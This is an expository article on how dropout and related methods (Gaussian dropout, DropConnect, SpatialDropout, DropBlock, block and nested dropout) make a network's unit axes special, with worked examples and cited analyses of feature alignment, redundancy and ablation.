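# How dropout affects basis privilege, redundancy and reliance on single units

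## Units, directions and the random masking of activations

Dropout is a method for training artificial neural networks. At each training step, it switches off a random selection of the network's internal units, each independently of the others, and the remaining units produce the output. Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues (2012) introduced it in *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* as a remedy for overfitting, the tendency of a network to fit accidents of its training examples that do not recur in new data. Dropout also affects the network internally. Because it acts on units one at a time, it treats single units differently from combinations of units. This might give units clearer meanings, leave the network with spare copies of the same information, or make it less dependent on any one unit. A network can show one of these effects without the others.

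### Units and directions

A feedforward network passes its input through a series of layers. Each unit, or neuron, in a hidden layer (a layer between input and output) takes a weighted sum of the numbers from the previous layer, adds a constant, and applies an activation function to the result. A common choice is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. The function's output is the unit's activation. For a given input, the activations of a layer with m units (a layer of width m) form its activation vector h = (h₁, …, hₘ). In a convolutional network, which slides the same small filters across an image, a unit here means one filter's whole map of responses.

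The activation vector h is a point in an m-dimensional space. Each unit supplies one coordinate axis, but the space has infinitely many other directions. The distance h extends along a direction d of length one is their dot product, which is the sum of the products of their matching coordinates. For example, h = (2, 4, 1, 3) extends 3 along the fourth unit's axis, (0, 0, 0, 1), and 5 along (½, ½, ½, ½), a direction that draws on all four units equally. A unit in the next layer computes the same kind of sum, because its incoming weights form a direction (up to a scale factor), so the network can use a quantity that no single unit in the current layer holds.

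Researchers hope to find features in these spaces, meaning properties of the input such as "this image contains a curve" or "this word is plural". In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) treat a feature as a direction in activation space. When several features are present, the activation vector is the sum of their directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature. They acknowledge that "feature" is hard to define. They prefer to define it as a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, though they call this definition slightly circular. A definition that mentions neurons biases the question of whether features line up with units, so it is safer here to use the word more broadly, for any property of the input that the network represents.

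### What dropout does to a vector

Let p be the dropout rate, the probability that a unit goes to zero. For each training example the program draws a number rⱼ for every unit j: 0 with probability p and 1 with probability 1 − p, with no regard to the draws for the other units. The list of these numbers is the mask. The program multiplies each activation by its rⱼ and divides the survivors by 1 − p:

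h̃ⱼ = rⱼhⱼ / (1 − p)

The later layers compute the output from h̃ instead of h, and training adjusts the weights to reduce the error of that output. A zeroed unit contributes nothing to the later layers, and its weights get no correction from that example. The next example gets a new mask. After training, the network uses all its units, with no mask or rescaling.

With h = (2, 4, 1, 3) and p = 0.5, suppose the mask is (0, 1, 0, 1). It sets units 1 and 3 to zero, leaving (0, 4, 0, 3), and division by 0.5 gives (0, 8, 0, 6). The reading along (½, ½, ½, ½), which was 5 for the intact vector, is now 7. The opposite mask, (1, 0, 1, 0), gives (4, 0, 2, 0) and a reading of 3. The average reading over all sixteen possible masks is 5. The purpose of the rescaling is to keep every unit's expected activation the same in training as in use. Dropout still adds noise, because it multiplies each activation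 by a random number with mean 1 and variance p/(1 − p). We can call this variance the dropout strength, λ. It equals 1 at p = 0.5 and 1/9 at p = 0.1.

Hinton and colleagues originally dropped each hidden unit with probability 0.5 during training, left the surviving units unscaled, and corrected for this at test time instead by halving the outgoing weights. In *Dropout*, a fuller account, Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues (2014) note that scaling up the surviving units during training is equivalent if the learning rate and initial weights are adjusted suitably. The *Dropout* documentation for PyTorch, a widely used software library, describes scaling during training. In the 2014 paper, p is the probability of *keeping* a unit, but in PyTorch and the formula above it is the probability of dropping one.

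Dropout's stated aim was to prevent co-adaptation, in which a unit is useful only in combination with particular other units. In a digit classifier, for example, one unit might respond too readily to the number 7, while another does nothing useful except cancel the first one's mistakes. Srivastava and colleagues explain that ordinary training allows this because it adjusts each weight given what all the other units are currently doing. They argue that such arrangements fit the training data but fail on new data, and compare them to a conspiracy that needs fifty people to play their parts, which they consider less likely to work than ten conspiracies of five. Under dropout, the units that a co-adapted unit depends on are often missing, so its output is often wrong. This is their hypothesis about why dropout works, and the evidence for it needs separate treatment.

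Hinton and colleagues also interpreted dropout as a way to average many models with little computation. Each mask selects a smaller network, and a layer of N units has 2ᴺ such networks, all sharing the same weights. Dropout trains a random sample of them, and the full network approximates the average of their predictions at test time. For a network with one hidden layer and a softmax output, which turns scores into probabilities, the full network's prediction exactly equals the geometric mean of theirs. This interpretation does not by itself imply anything about what individual units represent.

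### Privileged axes, aligned features, superposition and redundancy

A basis is a choice of coordinate axes, and a privileged basis is one whose axes the architecture or the training treats differently from other directions. Word embeddings, the vectors language models use to represent words, do not have a privileged basis. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could apply any invertible linear transformation to the embeddings and undo it in the weights that follow. This would change the coordinates but not the model's outputs, so there is no reason to expect any individual coordinate to be special.

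A ReLU removes this freedom to rotate the axes. It maps (1, −1) to (1, 0). But if we first rotate (1, −1) by 45 degrees to get (√2, 0), the ReLU leaves the vector unchanged, and rotating it back gives (1, −1). The result depends on which axes the ReLU acts along, so those axes are special. Dropout has a similar effect through training, because the result of zeroing individual coordinates also depends on the axes.

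Researchers define "privileged basis" in different ways. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, follow an older definition, in which the architecture *encourages* features to align with the axes. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) requires only that some function has made certain directions distinct; activations may align with those directions, anti-align, or show no relation to them. De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, define privilege by outcome, so an axis can count as privileged because it recurs in independently trained systems or because it matches an interpretable property. It is disputed whether dropout, by treating the axes specially, draws features onto them, so a definition that leaves this open is better here.

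A feature is axis-aligned if its direction lies along a single unit's axis. In a four-unit layer, a curve feature with direction (0, 1, 0, 0) is aligned because unit 2 carries all of it. With direction (½, ½, ½, ½), the same feature is spread over every unit. We should expect this kind of spreading when nothing favours the axes. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) note in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* that a feature in a random direction contributes roughly 1/√d of its size to each of d coordinates. In a layer of ten thousand units, that is about a hundredth. A feature can also fall between these cases and draw on only a handful of units.

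In superposition, a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. Suppose two units must represent three features. Three directions in a plane cannot all be at right angles, but they can point 120 degrees apart. If only the first feature is present, at strength 1, the readings along the three directions are 1, −½ and −½. The two −½ readings are interference, which a ReLU can remove because they are negative. If the first two features are present together, each at strength 1, their readings fall to ½ and the third goes to −1. The scheme therefore works acceptably only when the features seldom occur together. A space of n dimensions has only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular ones can grow exponentially with n.

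A polysemantic unit responds to several unrelated features, such as cats and cars. Superposition makes such units unavoidable because there are more features than units, but it is only one cause. Two features in a two-unit layer could each have their own axis, but they might instead lie along the diagonals, (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2. These directions are perpendicular, so the features do not interfere, but both units respond to both features. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) discusses this case, in which units are polysemantic even though there are as many units as features.

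Redundancy means that several units store the same information, so the information survives if some of them are lost. If units 1 and 2 both store the strength of the curve feature, either can be removed without losing it. Redundancy is different from spreading, though the two are easy to confuse. The two diagonal features above are spread across both units without redundancy, so if one unit is removed, neither feature can be recovered separately.

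### Special axes, aligned features and dependence on units

Whether the axes are special, whether features lie on them, and whether the network depends on single units are separate questions, and the claim that "dropout privileges the units" does not answer all three. To see the difference, we can compare four ways a layer might hold two features of independent strengths a and b.

| Activations of the units | Where the features lie | What survives the loss of unit 1 |
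|---|---|---|
| (a, b) | One axis each | b, and nothing of a |
| (a + b, a − b)/√2 | On the diagonals; both units are polysemantic | Only the difference between a and b |
| (a, a, b, b)/√2 | Each on two axes; every unit has one meaning | Both a and b |
| (a + b, a − b, a + b, a − b)/2 | Across all four axes; every unit is polysemantic | Both a and b |

The table has no column for whether the axes are special, because that depends on what the network and the training do to the layer and can't be determined from the stored numbers. A purely linear layer, trained by plain gradient descent without dropout, could end up holding (a, b), but a rotated version would have worked equally well, so the features sit on axes that are not special. A linear layer with dropout has special axes, and it can still represent the features in any of the four ways.

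A feature that lies strictly along one unit's axis cannot be redundant, because no other unit carries it and losing that unit loses the feature. In the third row, every unit has a single clear meaning, but neither feature is strictly axis-aligned, because each occupies two axes. Redundancy is therefore one way that units can have clear meanings without the features being strictly axis-aligned.

How much a network relies on a single unit also depends on the weights that read from the layer. In the third row, if the next layer reads a from unit 1 alone, the network can no longer use a when unit 1 is lost, even though unit 2 still holds a perfect copy. If the next layer averages the two copies, losing unit 1 halves the signal, which may or may not change the output. Conversely, a network can have strictly aligned features and still tolerate the loss of any one of them. For example, a bird classifier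 might have one unit for beaks and another for feathers, and classify an image as a bird if either is active. Without the beak unit, it no longer represents beaks, but it still recognises most birds.

### What is at stake in reading single neurons

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out how a trained network computes its outputs, partly so that people can oversee AI systems. It needs pieces small enough to study, and neurons are the obvious candidates. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) frames the issue as whether the features of individual neurons are significant, or whether information exists only at the level of the population. According to de Varda and colleagues, neuron-level analysis is justified if the axes are privileged, and methods that ignore the choice of axes then miss real structure, whereas if the axes are arbitrary,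 reading information off single neurons recovers nothing that reading it off a random direction would not.

Many researchers have stopped analyzing individual neurons because so many are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several things. They have turned to tools such as sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that represent a layer's activations using a larger set of features, with only a few active at a time. Arora and colleagues dispute the belief behind this change, so the choice of unit remains unsettled. De Varda and colleagues point out that a polysemantic unit may still carry more information about one of the things it responds to than a random mixture of units would, and in that case its axis is not arbitrary.

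These distinctions also affect how to interpret an ablation, the standard test in which a researcher fixes one unit's activation in a trained network, usually at zero, and sees what changes. If nothing changes, the unit may be irrelevant, or it may hold one of several copies of something essential. If a great deal changes, the unit may carry one important feature or a share of many minor ones. Knowing that the network was trained with dropout is not enough to tell which of these is true.

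## Why masking units one by one makes the coordinate axes special

Suppose a hidden layer has no activation function. It computes h = Ax from the input x, and the next layer computes y = Bh, where A and B are weight matrices. We can rotate the hidden layer by replacing A with QA, where Q is a rotation matrix. The activation vector is then Qh, which has the same length as h but points in a different direction. If we also replace B with BQᵀ, where Qᵀ is the reverse rotation, the output is BQᵀQAx. Since QᵀQ is the identity matrix, this equals the original output, BAx, and the training loss is unchanged.

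Plain gradient descent preserves this symmetry. If the starting weights are rotated, each step is rotated in the same way. So if the random starting weights have no preferred direction, the trained weights have none either, and a feature is no more likely to lie along a unit's axis than along any other direction. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (Godfrey, Brown and colleagues, 2022) shows which transformations of a layer the next layer can undo, for a range of activation functions. With no activation function, the next layer can undo every invertible linear transformation, including rotations.

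### What a mask does to the rotation

Dropout inserts another matrix between the two layers. *A Scale Mixture Perspective of Multiplicative Noise in Neural Networks* (2015) writes it as a diagonal matrix D of random numbers, one for each unit. With the rescaling used here, each diagonal entry is 0 or 1/(1 − p). The output during training is BDAx. For the rotated network it is BQᵀDQAx, and the rotation no longer cancels in general, because D is between Qᵀ and Q. It cancels only if DQ = QD.

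With a dropout rate of 0.5, a mask that keeps only the first of two units turns the activations (a, b) into (2a, 0). If we instead rotate the vector by 45 degrees, apply the mask and rotate back, we get (a − b, b − a). No mask applied directly could give this result, because masks never mix units.

Renumbering the units leaves dropout unchanged, because they all have the same dropout rate and independent draws. Flipping the sign of a unit's incoming and outgoing weights together also leaves it unchanged. Every other rotation or reflection changes it, at any dropout rate strictly between 0 and 1. To see this, consider the mask that keeps only unit j. Multiplying it by Qᵀ on the left and Q on the right gives a matrix that keeps only the direction given by the jth row of Q. That matrix is diagonal, as a mask must be, only if the row has a single nonzero entry. The same is true of every row,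 so a Q that leaves dropout unchanged can only reorder units and flip signs.

In *On the Implicit Bias of Dropout*, Mianjy, Arora and Vidal (2018) show that in a linear network with one hidden layer, rotating the hidden units leaves the ordinary squared loss unchanged but can change the term that dropout adds to it. They also point out that multiplying a unit's incoming weights by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number changes neither the squared loss nor the dropout term.

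The special axes are those along which the masks act. *Data Dropout in Arbitrary Basis for Deep Network Regularization* (2017) proposes masking along any chosen basis, and its simulations use a new random basis after every pass through the data.

### The shape of the noise

We can also describe the effect in terms of noise. Dropout multiplies unit i's activation hᵢ by a random number with variance λ, so the result has variance λhᵢ². Because the draws are independent, the noise in one unit is uncorrelated with the noise in another. The covariance matrix, which lists the variances on its diagonal and the covariances between units elsewhere, is therefore

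Cov(h̃) = λ · diag(h₁², …, hₘ²)

Wei, Kakade and Ma (2020), in *The Implicit and Explicit Regularization Effects of Dropout*, derive the same diagonal form, but their formula divides the dropout rate q by q − 1 instead of 1 − q, a sign error that would make the variance negative. Poole, Sohl-Dickstein and Ganguli (2014), in *Analyzing noise in autoencoders and deep networks*, leave the surviving units unscaled, so their formula has p(1 − p) in place of λ.

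We can call a later layer's weighted sum of the activations a readout. For a readout along a direction w of length one, the noise has variance

λ · (w₁²h₁² + … + wₘ²hₘ²)

For the earlier vector h = (2, 4, 1, 3) at p = 0.5, a readout of the fourth unit alone has variance 9, and a readout along (½, ½, ½, ½) has variance 7.5. This variance depends on which weight in w multiplies which activation, so the length of h and its angle to w are not enough to calculate it.

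Unlike dropout, additive Gaussian noise with the same variance σ² in every direction does not make the coordinate axes special. Every readout of length one has noise variance σ², whichever way it points, so rotating the layer changes nothing. Poole and colleagues show that in an autoencoder (a network trained to reproduce its input through a hidden layer) with linear output and squared-error loss, the noise adds σ² times the sum of the squared output weights to the loss. This is weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, and rotating the layer does not change it. Additive noise does break the rescaling symmetry, because a unit with larger activations and smaller outgoing weights passes on less noise. Dropout noise grows with the activation, so rescaling a unit gives no such advantage.

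*Removing the Feature Correlation Effect of Multiplicative Noise* (2018) suggests that this scaling of noise with activation may help explain why dropout works well. But the axes become special because each unit gets its own random number, not because of the scaling alone. If one random number multiplied all the units, the noise would still grow with the activations, but the readout variance would be λ(w·h)². That depends only on the lengths of w and h and the angle between them, so rotating both together would not change it.

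### Two features in two units

So far, this shows only that the noise has a preferred set of axes, not whether aligning a feature with one of them is better. A small example helps answer that, using numbers calculated from the variance formula rather than taken from a published paper.

In this example, a layer has two units and represents two features in perpendicular directions. A separate readout of length one along each direction recovers that feature. Only the first feature is present, with strength 1. The feature directions are (1, 0) and (0, 1) in the aligned arrangement, and (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2 in the diagonal one. With dropout probability p = 0.5, the four possible masks are equally likely.

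| Mask | Aligned: first readout | Aligned: second readout | Diagonal: first readout | Diagonal: second readout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both kept | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Unit 1 kept | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Unit 2 kept | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Neither kept | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Variance | 1 | 0 | ½ | ½ |

Dropout either doubles or removes an aligned feature, and the resulting noise never reaches the other feature's readout. A diagonal feature's own readout is steadier, but losing one unit makes the absent feature appear present, with positive or negative strength. For a general dropout strength, an aligned feature produces variance λ in its own readout and none in the other. A diagonal feature produces variance λ/2 in each. A feature at an angle θ from the first axis produces variance (λ/2)·sin²(2θ) in the other readout and the rest of λ in its own.

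The total is λ at every angle, so if the network is linear and errors in the two features count equally, the expected squared loss is the same for all these arrangements. Dropout still breaks the symmetry of the noise, since an observer could tell from the pattern of errors which arrangement the layer used.

### What can tip the balance

Unequal features can break the tie. Suppose an autoencoder uses the same weights to store and to read each feature, with weights of size 2 for one feature and 1 for the other, and the features are uncorrelated with mean square 1. If each feature has its own axis, dropout adds (2⁴ + 1⁴)λ = 17λ to the expected squared loss. If the features lie on the diagonals, each unit's squared weights sum to 2.5 and dropout adds 2 × 2.5²λ = 12.5λ, so spreading the features lowers the loss. Mianjy and colleagues prove more generally that, in such an autoencoder, if some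 units have larger weights than others, some rotation lowers the dropout term. The tie breaks only if the features differ both in the size at which the layer stores them and in the size of their readout weights.

A nonlinear readout can also break the tie. Suppose each readout passes through a ReLU and only the first feature is present. In the diagonal arrangement, the ReLU removes the negative leak but not the positive one, so the mean squared error in the second output falls from λ/2 to λ/4. The total is 3λ/4, compared with λ for the aligned arrangement, so spreading again gives the lower error.

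Other nonlinear readouts favour the axes. Let p = 0.2, and suppose a later unit activates only if the first readout exceeds 0.8. The aligned feature activates the later unit whenever unit 1 survives, which is 80% of the time. The diagonal feature gives a reading of 1.25 if both units survive but only 0.625 if one does, so it activates the later unit 64% of the time. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 raises this to 96%, but the diagonal feature's leak then activates an equivalent detector for the absent feature 16% of the time.

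Wei and colleagues give a general approximation for small noise. The loss that dropout adds is about

(λ/2) · (c₁h₁² + … + cₘhₘ²)

where cᵢ is the curvature of the loss along unit i's axis, meaning how sharply the loss bends as that unit's activation changes. If the curvature is the same in every direction, the formula depends only on the length of h, and the orientation drops out. This is why the equal linear features tied. Nonlinear later layers generally make the curvature differ between directions and between inputs, so the orientation matters.

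How often features occur together matters too. In the ReLU example, the diagonal arrangement has an advantage only when exactly one feature is present. If both are present at strength 1, the diagonal arrangement's activation vector is (√2, 0), no readout goes negative, and the error is 2λ, the same as in the other arrangement. If each feature is independently present with probability s, the diagonal arrangement reduces the average error by a fraction (1 − s)/4, which is close to a quarter for very sparse features and zero for features that are always present.

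All these comparisons hold the weights fixed. Training can adjust the readouts, their thresholds and the angles between features, so the comparisons show which pressures exist but not which has the most influence after training. Determining that requires experiments on small trained autoencoders.

### Does dropout privilege the neuron basis?

In most hidden layers, the coordinate axes are already special before dropout is added, because an activation function such as ReLU acts on each unit separately. Godfrey and colleagues show that the only invertible linear transformations applied before a ReLU that a later layer can undo are reorderings of the units combined with positive rescalings. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) lists the same two symmetries. Dropout preserves both, so adding it to a ReLU layer removes no further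 symmetry. It could still change how strongly features line up with the axes, and Godfrey and colleagues say that their theory leaves out the effects of regularization methods, which include dropout.

Their experiments suggest that this objection matters in practice. They trained a five-layer convolutional network to classify small photographs, transformed one layer just before its ReLU, froze the network up to that point and retrained the rest. A random rotation reduced accuracy much more than a random reordering and rescaling did. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* reports a similar test, in which retraining the later layers could not undo a random rotation.

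Godfrey and colleagues also compared units with a list of predefined visual concepts. In an ordinary ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, fewer units matched a concept after a rotation. Rotation caused no drop in a version without the ReLU at the end of each block. In ConvNeXt, a later design that also lacks this ReLU, the number of matches rose. The two networks without the ReLU had far fewer matches even before rotation, so they differ from the ordinary network in more than whether their axes are special. Still, this is good evidence that an activation function can make single units easier to interpret than mixtures of units, regardless of dropout's effect.

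The assumption is more plausible for a layer with linear maps on both sides. The residual stream of a transformer, the running sum of vectors that each layer reads from and adds to, nearly fits this description. But something other than dropout can still single out its axes. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage and colleagues found a few coordinates with extremely large values and suspected that the cause was Adam, a training algorithm that adjusts the step size for each weight separately. A later forum post, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, reports that a small language model trained with plain stochastic gradient descent had no privileged axes. An experiment on dropout in a linear layer therefore needs a comparison run with the same optimizer and no dropout.

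The algebra shows that dropout with independent masks treats the axes differently from other directions. It is less clear whether training responds to this difference, because the expected loss may not depend on the orientation, as with the two equal features. Dropout could still have an effect in that case because, as Wei and colleagues point out, it also makes each weight update noisier. They trained language models while averaging the loss over several masks at each step, which reduces this noise without changing the expected loss. Predictions on held-out text got worse as the number of masks rose, and adding the missing noise back restored them. Update noise therefore affects what a network learns, but these experiments did not measure the directions of features.

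Even if training does respond to the special axes, it may not move features onto them. The unequal features and the ReLU readout both favoured spreading features across units, while the high threshold favoured aligning them with single units. According to Elhage and colleagues, it makes sense to ask whether features align with units only if the basis is privileged, but their small networks often had special axes without aligned features.

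## Which kinds of dropout single out which axes

Training methods derived from dropout do not all make the same directions special. Each can be tested by rotating a layer, applying the noise, rotating back, and comparing the result with noise applied directly. If the two results have the same distribution, the noise does not distinguish the old axes from the rotated ones. For standard dropout, also called Bernoulli dropout because a weighted coin flip decides whether each unit is kept, only reorderings of the units and sign flips pass this test.

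If dropout multiplies several coordinates by the same random number, rotating those coordinates among themselves makes no difference, because scaling a vector and then rotating it gives the same result as rotating it and then scaling it. In most of the other cases, we can therefore find the special axes by checking which coordinates share a random number and which get their own.

### Gaussian noise in place of masks

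Multiplicative Gaussian dropout multiplies each unit's activation by a separate random number drawn from a normal distribution with mean 1 and variance λ. It weakens some units and strengthens others, but almost never sets one exactly to zero. The survey *Recent Advances in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2015) describes a related method, "fast dropout", which samples from a Gaussian approximation or integrates over it.

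Gaussian dropout singles out the same axes as Bernoulli dropout because its multipliers also form a diagonal matrix with independent entries. The two also produce the same noise covariance when their multipliers have the same variance.

In a linear network with squared loss, matching covariances are enough to make the two methods equivalent on average. Pal, Lane and colleagues (2019), in *On the Regularization Properties of Structured Dropout*, prove this for any random multipliers applied just before a linear output layer. The noise adds a penalty to the loss equal to the sum, over all pairs of units i and j, of

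κᵢⱼ (uᵢ·uⱼ)(vᵢ·vⱼ)

where uᵢ is the list of unit i's outgoing weights, vᵢ is the list of its activations over the training data, and κᵢⱼ is the covariance of the two units' multipliers after scaling each to have mean 1. For both Bernoulli and Gaussian dropout, κᵢⱼ is λ when i = j and 0 otherwise. The penalties are identical, so the best weights are too.

This equivalence can fail when later layers are nonlinear, because the full shape of the noise distribution then matters. In the earlier high-threshold example, Bernoulli dropout let an aligned feature activate the unit 80% of the time and a spread one 64%. Gaussian noise with the same variance, 0.25, gives about 66% for the aligned feature and 71% for the spread one. The special axes are the same under both, but Bernoulli noise favours putting the feature on an axis and Gaussian noise favours spreading it.

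The shape of the noise can matter even in the linear case, because it affects how much individual weight updates vary around their average. With squared loss, this variation depends on the fourth moment of the multipliers (the average fourth power of their distance from 1). At p = 0.5, the fourth moment is 1 for Bernoulli dropout and 3 for Gaussian noise with the same variance. At p = 0.1, Bernoulli dropout has the larger value, about 0.10 compared with 0.04, because it usually changes a unit only slightly but occasionally sets it to zero.

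### Masking weights instead of units

DropConnect sets individual weights to zero instead of activations, so each unit receives input from its own random subset of the units in the previous layer. *Regularization of Neural Networks using DropConnect* (Wan, Zeiler and colleagues, 2013) introduced it as a generalization of dropout for large fully connected layers.

A weight matrix W turns an input x into an output Wx. Dropout on the input changes the output to WDx, where D is the diagonal matrix of dropout multipliers. If we rotate this output with a matrix R, we get RWDx, and undoing the rotation returns exactly WDx. This is true for every rotation of the output, so dropout on a layer's input singles out only the input axes. All the outputs lose the same inputs at once, so their errors are generally correlated, and the pattern of correlation rotates with the outputs.

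DropConnect draws a separate random number for every entry of W. Output j then has noise variance

λ · (Wⱼ₁²x₁² + … + Wⱼₙ²xₙ²)

and the noise in one output is independent of the noise in another. This independence makes the output axes special too. Suppose that W has a single nonzero entry. Masking it has two possible results, since the entry either survives or vanishes. If a rotation on either side spreads this entry over several positions, masking has more than two possible results, because some of the pieces can survive without the others. A rotation that passes the test for every W can therefore only reorder units and flip signs, on the input side and on the output side alike. Particular weight matrices may have further symmetries.

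For example, let one input with value 1 feed two outputs, with p = 0.5. If its weights are (1, 0), the output under DropConnect is either (2, 0) or (0, 0). If its weights are (1, 1)/√2, each output is independently √2 or 0. In coordinates along the two diagonals, the output is then (2, 0), (1, 1), (1, −1) or (0, 0) with equal probability, so half the time it has a component perpendicular to the weight vector. Dropout on the input never produces such a component, whichever weights we use, because it keeps or removes the input's contribution to both outputs at once.

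The expected loss can depend less on the axes than the noise does. The total noise variance across the outputs is the same for DropConnect as for dropout on the input. If a squared loss applies directly to these outputs and weights them equally, their orientation doesn't affect DropConnect's expected loss. It generally does if another layer follows, because that layer may amplify the noise in some units more than in others.

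For this two-layer case, Pal and colleagues claim a closer equivalence, that DropConnect on the weights into a hidden layer adds the same penalty as ordinary dropout on that layer's units. Their proof contains an error, and the claim holds in general only if the products of different inputs average to zero. For example, if two inputs always equal 1 and a hidden unit has weights 1 and −1 on them, the unit's activation is always zero. Dropout on the unit then adds no noise, but DropConnect often removes only one of the weights, which gives a noise variance of 2λ. Pal and colleagues' numerical check could not expose the error because it used independent, standard normal inputs, for which the products do average to zero.

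With inputs like theirs, rotating the input does not change DropConnect's penalty, so only the hidden layer's orientation affects the expected loss. Real inputs such as neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated, so the input axes matter too.

### Channels and positions in image networks

A channel is one filter's map of responses in a convolutional network. Ordinary dropout draws a separate random number for every position in every channel, so it singles out both channels and positions. But neighbouring positions in a map usually hold similar values, so a later filter that averages them also averages out some of the noise. If it averages nine equal activations with independent masks, dropout strength falls from λ to λ/9.

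Tompson, Goroshin and colleagues (2014), in *Efficient Object Localization Using Convolutional Networks*, ran into this problem while training a network to locate human joints in images. Ordinary dropout generally lengthened training but did not prevent overfitting. They explain that when dropout removes one position, its neighbour still contributes nearly the same correction to the filter's weights. Dropout then slows learning without making the activations more independent.

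Their remedy, SpatialDropout, makes one draw per channel to keep or drop the channel's whole map. They report better performance with it, especially on the smaller of their two datasets, which had 3,987 training images. The later filter in the example above is now subject to the full strength λ, because all nine positions are dropped together.

We can write the activations as a matrix with one row per channel and one column per position. SpatialDropout multiplies each row by a random number. A rotation that mixes the columns in the same way for every row leaves this noise unchanged, but a rotation that mixes the rows generally changes it, so SpatialDropout singles out channels but not positions. If we treat each channel's whole feature map as one unit, SpatialDropout directly corresponds to dropout in a fully connected layer.

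*DropBlock* (Ghiasi, Lin and Le, 2018) removes square regions of a feature map. With 1 × 1 squares it resembles ordinary dropout, and with squares as large as the map it resembles SpatialDropout. Sizes in between are a compromise between the two. DropBlock picks random centres, sets a square around each one to zero, and scales up the remaining values. On a 14 × 14 map, a 7 × 7 square fits at 64 possible centres. To remove about 10% of the map, DropBlock picks each centre with probability 0.00625, which gives 0.4 squares per map on average.

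If each channel has its own mask, DropBlock singles out both channels and positions. If all channels share one mask, every channel at a given position gets the same multiplier, so any rotation of the channels passes the test. The noise then removes parts of the image without singling out any feature axis. Ghiasi and colleagues tried both versions and found that separate masks tended to work better.

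Despite that result, their wider comparison gives little evidence that special channel axes help accuracy. A ResNet-50 classifier trained on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, reached 76.5% accuracy without any form of dropout, 76.8% with ordinary dropout, 77.4% with SpatialDropout and 78.1% with DropBlock. DropPath, which removes a whole layer's output and singles out no channels, reached 77.1%, more than ordinary dropout. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the mask's shape, because DropBlock was also applied to the connections that skip over layers, while dropout and SpatialDropout were not.

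Ghiasi and colleagues also looked at which parts of an image contributed to the network's class scores. With DropBlock, the network used several regions spread across the image, rather than the one or few it tended to rely on without it. They show this only in example images, with no overall measurement. If the pattern is general, masking regions encourages the network to use evidence from more of them, which is different from giving each region its own feature.

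### Blocks of hidden units

Pal and colleagues analyze a simplified DropBlock that divides a fully connected hidden layer into non-overlapping blocks of r units and drops or keeps each block as a whole. Because the units in a block share one random number, any rotation within a block leaves the noise unchanged. The noise therefore singles out the blocks, but no axes inside them. With r = 1 this is ordinary dropout, and with one block covering the whole layer, it singles out no direction.

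The penalty has the same symmetry. It is λ times the sum of the squared sizes of the blocks' contributions to the output, where a block's contribution is the combined output of all its units over the training data. Rotating the units within a block changes neither its contribution nor the penalty. Pal and colleagues prove that all blocks make contributions of equal size at the best solution, generalizing a result Mianjy and colleagues proved for single units. The proof assumes that the dropout rate rises with the width of the layer. At a fixed rate, adding weaker copies of the blocks could make the penalty arbitrarily small.

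Larger blocks also change which overall functions the penalty favours. A linear network's map from inputs to outputs has a set of singular values, which measure how strongly it acts along perpendicular directions. If these are 3, 1 and 1, the smallest penalty for the map is, apart from a common factor, 25 with blocks of one unit, 13 with blocks of two and 11 with blocks of three. The first number is the square of the sum of the singular values, and the last is the sum of their squares. For block sizes in between, the penalty is the square of the spectral k-support norm. Ordinary dropout, which uses blocks of one unit, therefore tends more strongly to eliminate weak directions, while large blocks act more like shrinking the whole map.

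The results of training a small linear network agreed with this theory. Pal and colleagues also put an 80-unit layer near the end of a ResNet-50, dropped the layer's units in blocks of five, and trained the network on small images. The singular values of the network's predictions closely matched the theory, except for the smallest one. These experiments support the theory of the penalty, but they don't include measurements of where features lie within a block, which the theory doesn't predict either.

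### Nested dropout and the order of units

Nested dropout singles out more than the methods above because it distinguishes the units from one another. In *Learning Ordered Representations with Nested Dropout*, Rippel, Gelbart and Adams (2014) number the units of an autoencoder's hidden layer, draw a random cut-off b, keep units 1 to b and remove the rest. Unit 1 is therefore always present, and each later unit is present only if all the earlier ones are.

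A rotation passes the test only if it preserves the space kept by the mask at every cut-off. The cut-off b = 1 fixes the first axis, b = 2 then fixes the second, and so on. If every cut-off has a nonzero probability, only sign flips pass, so even swapping two units changes the noise.

In this case, particular features align with the special axes. Suppose the data vary along two perpendicular directions, with variance 4 along the first and 1 along the second, and a linear autoencoder stores them in two units using perpendicular directions of length one. When both units are present, it reproduces the data perfectly however we rotate the hidden layer. When only unit 1 is present, the squared error is 1 if that unit holds the stronger direction, 4 if it holds the weaker one, and 2.5 if each unit holds an equal mixture. If there is any chance of losing unit 2, the expected error is therefore lowest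 when unit 1 holds the stronger direction and unit 2 the weaker one. In the earlier tied-weight autoencoder with independent dropout, by contrast, spreading unequal features across units lowered the loss.

Rippel and colleagues prove the general version. An ordinary linear autoencoder finds the directions along which the data vary most, but it can store them in any invertible mixture. Nested dropout narrows the allowed mixtures without making the full reconstruction worse. If the output weight vectors must also be perpendicular and of length one, the solution is principal component analysis (PCA), with the direction of greatest variance in unit 1, the next in unit 2, and so on. The sign of each direction remains arbitrary, as does the choice of axes among directions with equal variance.

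This form of dropout clearly aligns single units with principal components, but these are directions of large variance and need not correspond to properties that a person would recognise. The ordering also makes the later units harder to train. In one experiment with 100 units, the probability of a cut-off above 50 was about 0.005, so the later units would hardly have learned. Rippel and colleagues dealt with this by fixing the early units once they had settled and moving on to the later ones.

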